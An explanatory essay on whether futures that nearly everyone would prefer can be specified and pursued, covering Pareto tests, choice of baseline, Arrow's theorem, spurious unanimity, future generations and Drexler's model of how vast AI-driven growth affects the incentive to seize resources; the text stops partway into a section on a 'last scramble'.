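# Whether broadly beneficial long-run futures can be identified and pursued as strategic goals

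## The idea of a long-run future that nearly everyone would prefer

A broadly beneficial future is one that nearly all affected parties would prefer to a stated alternative, such as the present or whatever would happen without a plan. Some writers hold that such futures exist over decades or centuries, that people can describe them well enough to plan for them, and that planning makes them more likely. Critics answer that people's wants differ too much for any such description to work, or that societies which organise themselves around a distant goal gain nothing from it or become tyrannies.

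One candidate is the "common-sense utopia" described in *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond. They are very happy, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, and able to choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people alive today would probably prefer this future to the present, but *No Easy Eutopia* argues that it could still fall far short of what humanity might achieve, for instance if its people held a mistaken view of how to treat digital minds. The paper also defines a more demanding standard, the "near-best future", which has at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

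The dispute involves three questions with separate answers. One is whether anyone can specify a future that nearly everyone would prefer. The description has to be definite enough to plan from, and nearly everyone has to still prefer that future once they know the details, so a list of pleasant things is not enough.

Even if nearly everyone would prefer a particular future, aiming at it may not make it more likely. People could agree on the goal but have no influence over whether they reach it. Trying could also make things worse, if those in charge of the plan use force on anyone who wants something else.

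Another question is whether pursuing such a future is worth more than other uses of the same effort. Moorhouse and MacAskill frame part of this question as a comparison between two quantities, the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century and the value of the future if it does. If, to use invented numbers, the chance is 80% and the future would then reach 10% of its potential, the expected value is 8% of that potential. Removing all the remaining risk would raise this to 10%, while doubling the value of the surviving future would raise it to 16%. But if a society that survives would drift towards an excellent outcome anyway, reducing the risk would gain more, and aiming for a better future would add little. The calculation also leaves out how hard each quantity is to change.

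### The basic terms

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If two children each prefer the other's sandwich, swapping is a Pareto improvement. Almost any large change to a society hurts somebody, so advocates of shared futures usually loosen the test to "nearly everyone".

Any claim that people would be better off also needs a baseline for comparison. A future that is better than the present may still be worse for some people than what would have happened if no one had pursued it.

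How easily everyone can gain at once depends on what they want. People have diminishing utility for most goods, meaning that each further unit is worth less to them than the one before. A second winter coat, for example, is worth less than the first. With linear preferences, each further unit is worth as much as the first. A donor who buys vaccines for a poor region may care as much about the ten-thousandth dose as about the first. The value of a positional good depends on having more of it than others. For example, only one runner can win a race, even if all the runners get faster.

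These differences determine how much growth can reduce conflict. Someone with diminishing utility who already has plenty gains little by fighting for more. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals for life after the arrival of very capable AI, points out that abundance does not reduce conflict in this way when preferences are linear. Rivalry over status is even harder to reduce, because one person's rise in rank is another's fall, however wealthy both become.

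Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society has become practically impossible to change. Long-run planning is appealing because it could lock in a good arrangement for centuries, and dangerous because it could lock in a bad one for just as long. It may be impossible to avoid lock-in altogether because, as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes, a rule against permanent rules would itself have to be permanent. Constitutions that are hard but not impossible to amend offer a partial solution.

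### A short history

Plato described an ideal city in the *Republic*, but the word "utopia" comes from Thomas More, whose Latin book of 1516 portrayed an invented island and its customs, partly as satire. By the nineteenth century, such a book could start a political movement. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) follows a man who falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find the United States a socialist utopia. It sold more than a million copies, and its admirers formed over 160 clubs to spread its ideas. Even a vision this popular can be far from one that nearly everyone would prefer. Scholars count more than 150 sequels and fictional replies to the novel, some defending Bellamy's society and others attacking or ridiculing it.

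The twentieth-century reaction grew out of fascism, Soviet communism and the Second World War. In April 1945 *Reader's Digest* printed a condensed version of *The Road to Serfdom* by the economist Friedrich Hayek, which the IEA (2005), a free-market institute in London, later reissued. Hayek compared a people who agree to plan without agreeing on goals to travellers who commit to a journey together before deciding where to go. Most of them may end up somewhere they never wanted to be. He argued that no parliament can agree on how to direct all of a nation's resources, so it hands the task to experts and eventually to someone with dictatorial power.

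The philosopher Karl Popper argued in his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence* that no science can settle which ideal society is right, and that those who pursue one must therefore end up suppressing their rivals. He favoured piecemeal reform instead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he at first counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though readers today tend to see the Soviet five-year plans as utopian, so the distinction between piecemeal and utopian projects was evidently hard to draw at the time.

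In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Isaiah Berlin called a perfect whole in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent" because some great goods exclude others. For example, total liberty for the powerful is incompatible with a decent life for the weak. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf wrote in 1990 that any utopia is "of necessity a closed society".

These critics mostly had in mind a complete ideal society. A future that nearly everyone prefers to the present is a less demanding goal, and Berlin's argument against perfection does not rule it out. Popper did not object to political ideals as such, and he thought an international court and police force were well worth attempting.

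The engineer Eric Drexler gave a talk in London to an audience from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) described futures that "more or less everyone" would prefer, and suggested that if people seriously discussed and planned for them, "perhaps we can get there". He argued that AI could increase total wealth so much that rivals would do better to accept a reasonable share than to fight for the whole. He wanted policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. He conceded that governments did not yet treat such assumptions as respectable, and proposed working out the policies in advance so that they would be ready when events discredit business as usual.

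Drexler's 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, restates the aim as reachable futures that a wide range of present actors would strongly prefer to today's world. It sets aside the upheaval that very capable technology would bring, which is a large omission because many people may care more about the upheaval than about their share of the new wealth.

The philosopher William MacAskill has since made a related complaint. In a 2025 interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, he said that companies were openly trying to build AI as capable as humans, while nobody had a picture of a good society in which people live alongside trillions of AI beings. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the same year that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, is about how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill followed it in January 2026 with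 Forethought's *Viatopia*, on what should come after superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every domain). He proposes aiming for an intermediate state from which society could find its way to a near-best future.

MacAskill writes that almost no one has put forward a positive vision. This is a little too strong, because *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts existing proposals into five families. The survey reports that most proposals describe where society should end up but skip the dangerous period before it gets there. This narrower claim is probably more accurate than MacAskill's.

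### Why disasters are easier to agree on

Societies seem to agree more easily on which futures to avoid than on which to pursue, and several of these writers have tried to explain why.

Popper argued that people can discuss existing evils more productively than ideal goods because they have experience of the evils. Poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease make people miserable every day, and those who escape them meet others who can describe them. People know ideal goods "only from our dreams", so an impartial judge has nothing to assess. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper also argued that a plan for a single institution, such as health insurance or an arbitration court, is less controversial than a plan for the whole of society because it does less damage if it fails.

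Experience cannot explain why people agree about disasters that nobody has lived through, such as human extinction. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explains this agreement better, arguing that extinction, mass suffering and permanent disempowerment are recognisable failures under nearly every system of values, whereas a good future requires choices across a much larger range of possibilities, which people judge by different values. People whose projects conflict still share a reason to prevent extinction, because it would end all their projects.

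In the IEA text, Hayek writes that people seem to agree more easily on a negative programme, such as hatred of an enemy or envy of the better off, than on any positive task. A leader who unites people against something also remains free to choose what to do afterwards. Easy agreement is therefore weak evidence that people have agreed on something worth doing.

People don't agree on every disaster either. Moorhouse and MacAskill list what different moral outlooks count as a catastrophe already under way: for opponents of abortion, more than 70 million abortions a year; for environmentalists, climate change and the loss of species; for most religions, the number of people who follow the wrong faith or none; and for socialists, capitalism and extreme inequality. These disagreements about evils are as deep as any about ideals. Some people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, even welcome the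 replacement of humanity by AI, which they see as something like one generation succeeding another.

Agreement looks most secure on harms that would fall on nearly everyone, whatever their moral views. It is hard to tell from these texts how secure that agreement is, because none of the authors measured it and Popper simply called it a fact.

Popper concluded from the asymmetry that we should work directly on the most urgent evils and leave happiness to private effort. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* draws the opposite conclusion, that positive goals need more work, because the futures that merely avoid catastrophe are too numerous and varied to guide decisions. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill objects to Popper's view because addressing urgent problems can require conflicting actions. Faster AI progress might cure diseases sooner, while slower progress would leave time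 to build security and better judgement, and a list of evils doesn't show how to choose between them.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Theory and surveys mainly help establish whether anyone can specify a broadly beneficial future. Economic models can show what preferences would allow all parties to gain, and philosophical argument can identify goods that are incompatible with one another. Surveys can show whether people's actual preferences are at all close to those in the models, to the extent that people report them accurately.

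Whether aiming for such a future helps bring it about is a causal question. Small-group experiments can test whether people with opposed interests reach agreement and whether a shared goal changes what they do. The history of real plans shows what happened at full scale, but we cannot observe how a country that adopted a goal would have fared without it, so it is often unclear how much the goal contributed. Evidence about long-range forecasting also matters, because planners can hardly pursue a distant goal if they cannot foresee the effects of their actions. Judging whether the effort is worthwhile requires all of this evidence, plus an estimate of what the same money and attention would achieve elsewhere.

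No study can observe the long run directly. Surveys record what people say now about a society none of them has lived in. Experiments end after hours or months. Historians can follow only older plans to their end, and those were made under conditions that may not return. To draw conclusions about the next century or two from any of this evidence, researchers have to assume that the patterns they found will persist.

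## Whose preferences count, and compared with what

Anyone who claims that nearly everyone would prefer a certain future has to say what the alternative is, whose preferences count and how many people can disagree before the claim fails. Different answers can change whether the claim is true.

In a hypothetical country, 60% of people live in cities, 32% farm and 8% mine coal. The table shows how highly each group rates the present and three possible futures. Each group uses its own scale, so a farmer's 7 may not mean the same as a miner's 7.

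| Group | Share of population | The present | No plan | Rival plan | Proposed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-dwellers | 60% | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Farmers | 32% | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Miners | 8% | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Everyone prefers the proposed plan to the present. Support falls to 92% when the alternative is no plan, because the miners would do better without one, and to 68% when the alternative is the rival plan, because the farmers would do better under it. If nobody may dissent, the proposed plan passes only against the present. If up to 10% may dissent, it also passes against no plan, but with a 5% limit it fails that comparison. It also matters whether people or groups are counted. If each group had one vote, as states do in many treaty talks, one group in three would dissent whether the alternative was the rival plan or no plan.

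The present is the easiest baseline to beat. In the table, everyone also prefers the rival plan, and even having no plan, to the present, so passing this test does not show that planning is worthwhile. Drexler nevertheless uses the present as the baseline for what he calls Paretotopian outcomes. He adds in a footnote that whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, is preferable to the present is "in practice a moot point", presumably because great change is coming anyway. The present does have one advantage as a baseline: people know what it is like, whereas the future without a plan is a forecast that the parties may dispute.

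### Baselines that mislead

In climate policy, much depends on the forecast of what would happen without a plan. An article on the website Resilience argues that treating climate damage separately from the cost of cutting emissions has made it easier for policymakers to see only the cost. If the forecast leaves out the floods a policy would prevent, the policy looks like an expense with no benefit.

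An accurate baseline can still be unfair. *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change* (Budolfson 2021) examines proposals to cut emissions while leaving nobody worse off than under business as usual. In one version, poor countries that are vulnerable to climate change pay rich countries to emit less. The philosopher John Broome prefers a version in which future generations bear the cost, but concedes that the victims would in effect be bribing polluters not to harm them. Both sides count as better off only because they are compared with an unjust starting point.

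Budolfson also doubts that payments between countries could leave everyone alive today better off. In William Nordhaus's RICE model, a standard economic model of climate change, an optimal and globally uniform carbon tax keeps output in every region below its no-policy level until nearly 2100, so transfers between countries during that period could not compensate everyone. Transfers from later, richer generations might, so whether everyone can be compensated depends on how far into the future the comparison extends.

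Parties can change the baseline as well. A country that would lose by cutting emissions may gain from cutting them once its trading partners threaten tariffs on countries that refuse. Budolfson favours such tariffs as an alternative to paying polluters, and they may well be fairer. But if a plan's supporters are allowed to make the alternative worse until everyone prefers the plan, almost any plan can pass. A useful baseline therefore excludes penalties that supporters introduce to win agreement. Opponents can also exploit the test, since a country whose consent is essential may refuse a deal that benefits it to seek a larger payment.

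If the test allows some dissent, using it repeatedly can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a country adopts ten reforms. With each one, 90% of people gain 1 point and the other 10% lose 20 points, and a different 10% lose each time. Every reform passes with 90% in favor. After all ten, each person has gained 9 points and lost 20, a net loss of 11. Planners can avoid this by keeping one baseline for the whole series and limiting how much any dissenter may lose.

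### Most futures remain unranked

A strict Pareto test, which allows no losers, avoids that trap but leaves most pairs of futures unranked. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) analyses a negotiation game for language models that has 720 possible deals. Without a fallback for each party, 705 of these would be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other deal would help one party without hurting another. The game gives each party a fallback score, and every acceptable deal beats that baseline. But once the players have found an acceptable deal, almost any change that helps one party hurts another. The baseline therefore rules out unacceptable deals but gives little help in choosing among the rest.

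The wording of the test also matters. Someone might find life in a monastery neither better nor worse than life in an orchestra, but not exactly as good either. Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that many writers call an option better overall if it is better for someone and "not worse" for everyone else. That rule can rank options in a circle when people find them incomparable in this way. The standard rule avoids this problem by requiring the option to be "at least as good" for everyone else.

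To rank all the futures, planners would need a rule for combining people's preferences, and majority voting can fail at this. Suppose three equal groups are choosing between plans for growth, leisure and wilderness, and rank them as follows:

- growth, leisure, wilderness
- leisure, wilderness, growth
- wilderness, growth, leisure

A country might have to choose among plans that favor growth, leisure or wilderness. If two of its three groups prefer growth to leisure, two prefer leisure to wilderness, and two prefer wilderness to growth, then whichever plan it chooses, two of the groups would rather have another.

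The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He asked for a rule that meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the rule.
- No single person's strict preferences prevail in every case.
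- The ranking of any two options depends on people's preferences between those two and not on how they rank a third.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

The best reply is that advocates of a shared future need only show that nearly everyone prefers it to one baseline. This does not require a complete ranking, and Arrow's theorem does not prevent it. The theorem becomes relevant when several futures pass this test, as the proposed and rival plans both do in the table.

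The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes several ways to choose in such cases, each of which drops or changes part of Arrow's set-up. Majority voting works if an odd number of voters can place all the options on a single line, such as from cold to hot, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from a favourite point. There is some evidence that discussion moves people towards preferences of this kind. But long-run futures differ in liberty, equality, population and much else, so a single line seems unlikely to capture them. People could instead grade each future as, say, excellent, good or poor, and choose the one with the highest median grade. This works only if they mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Measuring how strongly people feel helps only if planners can compare strength of feeling between people, a comparison Arrow thought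 meaningless.

### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

People sometimes agree on a plan only because they disagree about what it will do. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) describes a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some inhabitants welcome the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin calls their unanimity spurious. He argues that it gives an outside funder no reason to build, because the two groups' reasons conflict.

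In an invented example, modernisers value a transformed country at 10 and a bridge that changes little at −2, compared with having no bridge. Traditionalists value the same outcomes at −10 and 2. Modernisers put the chance of transformation at 80%, so they expect a value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. Traditionalists put it at 10%, so they expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. Both groups therefore favour the bridge, but it cannot be a good bet for both, because its expected value is positive for modernisers only if the true chance of transformation is above one in six, and for traditionalists only if it is below that.

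Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a remedy. Everyone must prefer the plan, and there must be some single belief about its effects under which everyone would prefer it. The bridge fails this test, but it would pass if it also brought everyone cheap medicine worth 3 points, because both groups would then gain at any chance of transformation below about 42%.

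In *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues set a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the plan under each party's beliefs. The bridge fails this test even with the medicine, because the traditionalists would expect to lose 4.6 points at the modernisers' figure of 80%. The stricter test seems better for long-run plans that are hard to reverse, since a plan that passes is a good bet for everyone whichever party is right, but it lets one group with wild beliefs block a sensible plan.

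Both tests are easiest to apply when people can assign probabilities to what might happen, and few people can do that for events a century away. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, suggest that the shared-belief test may be too narrow in such cases. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds that agreement can be spurious even when everyone accepts the same range of plausible probabilities. A planner can still ask supporters what they expect to happen and check whether they would keep their support if their opponents turned out to be right.

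This check matters most when opposing sides agree on a procedure because each expects to win. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes more than two-thirds of voters share its view.

Unanimous opinions can also be wrong because people have not pooled what they know. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and few white ones, then put it back. Each sees only their own ball and privately reports that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone would say this only if they had drawn a white ball and assumed the other person's was black. So both drew white, the number is even, and their unanimous opinion is false. If they had heard each other's answers, both would have changed their minds. Surveying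 people separately about a plan could produce the same kind of false agreement.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

A plan that runs for a century or more affects who will be alive to benefit from it. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that each person grows from a particular egg and sperm. A policy that alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children will therefore change who is born.

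The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's example of a community that depletes its resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries, and after that the quality of life is much lower. Yet the later people would probably never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off, although it still seems wrong.

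Preferences do not resolve the problem. Different people would exist under depletion than under conservation, and everyone in each group might prefer the future that contains them.

A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that choices of this kind wrong nobody. Total utilitarians instead compare the sum of well-being in each future, regardless of who enjoys it. They can condemn depletion, but they must also rank a trillion lives worth 1 point each above ten billion lives worth 80 points each, an implication that Parfit called repugnant. Parfit later considered a principle on which an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet worked out such combined views in enough detail to test them.

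Planners don't need a full theory of whose preferences count. They can ask present people which future they prefer, and separately require that the plan leave later people, whoever they turn out to be, with resources at least as good as they would have had without it. Those resources include a stable climate as well as machines and buildings. This seems the most workable approach, but it can mislead if the plan also increases the population, because more people would then share the same resources. Proposals should therefore state the expected population.

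### Animals and digital minds

People disagree about whether animals and digital minds are stakeholders. On one view, only humans are, and an animal's suffering affects how good a future is only if some human cares about it. On another, any being whose life can go well or badly is a stakeholder in its own right.

On the wider view, counting how many individuals favor a future no longer works, because chickens alone outnumber humans roughly three to one and cannot compare two futures. Digital minds would raise a different problem if they had interests, because their makers could create millions of copies or design them to like the plan.

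For beings that cannot state a preference, planners can consider welfare instead. Mongin distinguishes welfare from preference even for humans, since a smoker may prefer to keep smoking although quitting would be better for them. Researchers can study whether hens are in pain without asking what hens want for the long-run future. Planners would still have to decide how much weight to give a hen's pain against a human's convenience, and they cannot settle that by counting preferences.

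Since the dispute over whose preferences count is unlikely to end soon, a proposal can include separate verdicts for humans alone, for humans and animals, and for humans, animals and digital minds. A future with cheaper meat from factory farms might pass if only humans count but fail if animals are included. The count should exclude any minds that supporters create to win approval for the proposal.

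### Present, informed and reflective preferences

Even for adult humans, "prefer" can mean at least three things. One is present preferences, which people hold now, knowing only what they know now. To measure these, researchers need a representative sample and questions whose answers do not change much when the wording changes slightly.

Informed preferences are those people would hold if they understood a plan's likely effects. Mongin notes that people who favour one route for a new motorway may not have thought about its environmental consequences. Researchers can test for such gaps by giving a randomly chosen group accurate information and time to discuss it, then comparing its answers with those of a group that received neither. They would also have to show that other fair presentations of the facts lead to similar answers.

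Preferences after reflection are those people would hold once they had examined their values as well as the facts, perhaps over many years. Surveys cannot measure them. An advocate would need evidence that different reasonable ways of reflecting lead people to favour the same future, and whether they do is an open question.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and with context. It proposes that the affected parties negotiate standards for how each AI system should behave, rather than have their preferences added up. If this is right, people partly create a shared future by negotiating, and no survey could fully establish in advance that one exists.

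Present preferences are the easiest to test but the least informative about a society nobody has seen. Preferences after reflection suit long-run questions better but are open to abuse, because a planner can always claim that opponents would agree if they thought harder. Informed preferences are probably the best standard for now. A proposal that most people still reject once they understand it should not count as broadly beneficial, even if its supporters think people would accept it after further reflection.

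### What a proposal must state

Drexler's definition of a Paretotopian outcome puts no number on "almost everyone" and does not say which kind of preference it means. Before anyone can test whether a future is broadly beneficial, its advocates have to state:

1. What the future contains, by what date, and what people would go through on the way there, in enough detail that two readers would agree on whether a given society fits the description.
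2. The baseline, with a forecast if it is not the present. It should stay fixed through every step of the plan and leave out threats that supporters make to win agreement.
3. Who counts as a stakeholder, whether the count is of individuals, groups or states, and how the verdict changes if animals or digital minds join the list.
4. What share of stakeholders may dissent, how much any of them may lose, and who would compensate them.
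5. Whether the claim concerns present, informed or reflective preferences, and what information or process of reflection it assumes.
6. How likely each main effect is, and whether each group would still prefer the plan if another group's estimates were correct.
7. What the plan leaves to people who do not yet exist, and how many of them it expects there to be.
8. If several futures pass, how people would choose among them.
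9. What finding would show that the claim is false.

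## When growth in total wealth aligns rival interests

Drexler uses the name Paretotopia for futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer. His case for it starts from a model of two rivals dividing a resource. He argues that rivals who would fight over a fixed total have much less reason to fight when the total is about to grow a thousandfold. This follows from the arithmetic only if a fight would destroy the growth both sides hope for.

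### Dividing a fixed total, a larger one and a vast one

In the version Drexler published in 2024, two actors share one unit of resources, so anything one gains, the other loses. He assumes logarithmic utility, a form of diminishing utility in which every doubling of a person's holdings is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A lopsided split is therefore wasteful because the loser gives up more utility than the winner gains, but the two actors still want opposite things.

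Next, the total grows to 1.5. If each actor started with 0.5, both can gain by taking 0.75. But each is also strongly tempted to grab more, because an actor who takes 90% gets 1.35 and leaves the other with 0.15, far less than before.

Finally, the total grows to 1,000. An even split gives each actor 500. If one takes 90%, the other still has 100, which is 200 times what they started with. Drexler concludes that, at this scale, getting a reasonable share of the growth matters much more than getting the larger share. Trying to take everything also risks provoking resistance, and Drexler said in the 2018 talk that, given this risk, it is worse than settling for a division that looks fair.

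Growth on this scale has always been too slow to affect such decisions. Drexler gives 3.5% a year as the typical growth rate of the world economy. At that rate, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. He thinks advanced AI could bring a thousandfold increase within the period that decision-makers plan for.

### How much risk a seizure is worth

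A small addition to Drexler's model lets us calculate how much risk would deter a seizure, which he does not do. Suppose each actor starts with 0.5 and can either accept half of the enlarged total or try to seize 90% of it. A failed attempt starts a conflict that destroys all the growth and leaves the actor with 0.5.

Call the enlarged total T and the chance of failure p. If utility is zero at the starting point, holding an amount x is worth ln(x/0.5), where ln is the natural logarithm. Half of the total is then worth ln(T), and 90% of it is worth ln(1.8T). Failure is worth 0. Seizing pays if

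(1 − p) × ln(1.8T) > ln(T), which means p < ln(1.8) / ln(1.8T).

When the total is 1.5, the limit is 0.588/0.993, or about 59%, so an actor would do better to attempt the seizure even if it were somewhat more likely to fail than to succeed. When the total is 1,000, the limit falls to 0.588/7.496, or about 8%.

With linear utility, an actor values the last unit of wealth as much as the first. Seizing is then the better choice if 0.9T(1 − p) + 0.5p is more than 0.5T, which means p must be below 0.4T/(0.9T − 0.5). As T grows, this limit falls only from 71% to 44%, so such an actor will still take large risks for a bigger share, however rich everyone is about to become.

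All these figures assume that a failed attempt wipes out the growth. If the growth goes ahead anyway and the loser ends up with 10% of the enlarged total, the limit under logarithmic utility becomes ln(0.9/0.5) / ln(0.9/0.1), or about 27%. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the total, which cancels out of the formula.

The table shows the highest chance of failure at which seizing still pays.

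| Enlarged total | Growth destroyed, logarithmic utility | Growth destroyed, linear utility | Loser keeps 10%, logarithmic utility | Loser keeps 10%, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 71% | 27% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 47% | 27% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 44% | 27% | 50% |

In this model, abundance discourages seizure only because a fight would destroy it, which gives the actor more to lose. Growth adds less deterrence if a fight would be ruinous anyway. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the actor with only a tenth of what they started with, as a nuclear war might. The logarithmic limit is then already down to 18% when the total is 1.5, and a total of 1,000 lowers it only to 6%.

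The chance that a demand fails may also change as the total grows. If the total is 1.5, a victim who gives in to a 90% demand ends up with 0.15, so it makes sense to fight to keep the original 0.5. If the total is 1,000, giving in leaves the victim with 100 rather than the 0.5 left by fighting. A victim who cares only about resources should then give in, which makes the demand safer to make. But if both actors reason this way, both may demand 90% and expect the other to back down. Drexler expects unfair demands to meet opposition. He may be right, but in the thousandfold case the opposition would have to come from anger at unfairness or fear of what the richer side would do next.

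### Evidence from civil wars

Economists who study civil war have found similar offsetting effects. Blattman and Miguel (2009), in *Civil War*, review models in which two sides divide their resources between producing and fighting, and the winner takes what both have produced. People in a richer country lose more by leaving work to fight, but the winner also gains more. They credit the political scientist James Fearon with showing that the two effects can cancel out, for instance if the state gets all its revenue by taxing its citizens' incomes.

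Poor countries have more civil wars, which seems to support Drexler. Blattman and Miguel call this one of the most robust findings in the field, but warn that war also makes countries poor. In *Economic shocks and civil war*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) used a formal model to test the common explanation that the poor fight because they have little to lose. This explanation could not account for the higher rate of war in poor countries, but it did account for wars that break out when incomes fall, because people temporarily have less to lose while the prize for winning remains.

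The source of the wealth also matters. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflicts?*, combined 46 natural experiments on changes in commodity prices. On average, the changes had no effect on the likelihood of conflict. But higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that armed groups can easily loot increased it.

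A thousandfold expansion is very different from a rise in the price of coffee, so these results can only suggest what to look for. Growth seems to reduce rivalry when people have to keep working together to produce it, and to intensify rivalry when whoever holds the site can collect the proceeds. Automated factories need few workers, so the wealth they produce might resemble oil more than crops. If a victor could capture the factories intact, the 27% limit would be closer to the truth than the 8% limit.

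### How the choice looks from today

Drexler acknowledges that logarithmic utility does not by itself make a larger share less attractive. Taking 90% instead of half adds 0.588 to utility, whatever the total. But the gain from sharing equally rises with the total, so the extra from seizing more becomes relatively smaller. When the total is 1.5, an equal share brings a gain of 0.405, and a successful seizure would more than double it. When the total is 1,000, an equal share brings a gain of 6.9, and a successful seizure would add less than a tenth to that.

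He thinks real people would care even less about the larger share than the formula implies. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be very keen to double it, but if they were choosing between $100 million and $200 million a year, they would be excited mostly about the first $100 million. Some wants can also be fully satisfied. Suppose utility approaches a ceiling, so that holding x is worth 1 − 0.5/x. If failure destroys the growth, the highest acceptable risk when the total is 1,000 falls to about 0.04%. The surveys discussed later partly address whether most people's wants are like this.

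The argument also needs the actors to see the whole expansion as one decision. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his series of posts, repeats this condition, describing a single large move rather than a series of small steps. Ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024, but an actor who looks only one doubling ahead, and expects a failed seizure to cost only that doubling, will accept a 46% chance of failure every time. With annual growth of 3.5%, an actor who looks one year ahead will accept a 94% chance.

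Even a deal that everyone welcomes in advance may come under strain later. Once each side has 500 and is used to it, they no longer risk losing the growth by quarrelling. They are again dividing a fixed total, and 900 looks much better than 500. A lasting agreement would have to bind them even at that point.

Drexler also lists religion, ethnicity, grievance and threats to security as causes of war that have become partly independent of the competition for land, and he expects the effects of that competition to last even if it ends. He argues that very unequal wealth becomes easier to accept when everyone lives well. In the 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires building starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. He thinks that a growing share of what people value will be information, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. These points help with envy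 of possessions but do little to satisfy people who want power over others, a desire Drexler calls "problematic".

Some prizes also cannot grow. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* gives the example of two groups that claim the same holy site. The usual proposal is a lottery, but the paper points out that nobody has explained who would run it or make the losers accept the result.

### Wealth does not provide security

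A rival's wealth may be harmless in itself, but the rival can turn it into weapons. If one side has 900 units of wealth and the other has 100, the poorer side may live very well and still be unable to defend itself. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* concedes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security".

A payoff table in Drexler's May 2025 post *Coercive Cooperation* shows how serious this gap is. Two great powers each choose between cooperating and trying to dominate. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both try, the outcome for each is uncertain and could be as good as 100 or as bad as −100.

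The gap between 95 and 100 reflects Drexler's view that abundance leaves little to gain by winning. He adds in a footnote that the gap may understate the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred soil. With these payoffs, each side still does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. Domination brings 100 instead of 95 if the rival cooperates, and if the rival also seeks domination, joining the struggle offers at least a chance of winning, while cooperating means certain defeat. Yet both sides would prefer mutual cooperation to the struggle.

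Drexler writes that states would choose cooperation if they had mutual confidence and understood their options. He looks to defence for that confidence. If a cooperating state can protect itself, its rival cannot gain the 100 and the state no longer risks losing 100. Even a fairly small chance of defeat would then deter an attack. If an attempt at domination either wins 100 or loses 100, a chance of failure above 2.5% makes it worse than a secure 95.

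Drexler draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 work on the security dilemma, in which the weapons one state buys for protection frighten others into arming as well. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and mildest when defence has the advantage and the difference is clear. Drexler believes advanced AI could move the world from the worst case to the mildest by designing defensive weapons and helping each side verify what the other has built.

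This makes security a separate condition of Paretotopia, and probably the hardest one to meet. The main puzzle about civil war, according to Blattman and Miguel's review, is why groups fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Two common answers are that each side hides its strength and that neither can make a binding promise. Growth makes a settlement more valuable, but it doesn't reveal either side's strength or make promises binding.

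### The scramble before abundance

Even if everyone would be content once the wealth had arrived, they might fight over who holds a strong position when it does. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this a "last scramble", which would take place while AI was advancing quickly and before anyone had built the institutions for sharing its benefits.

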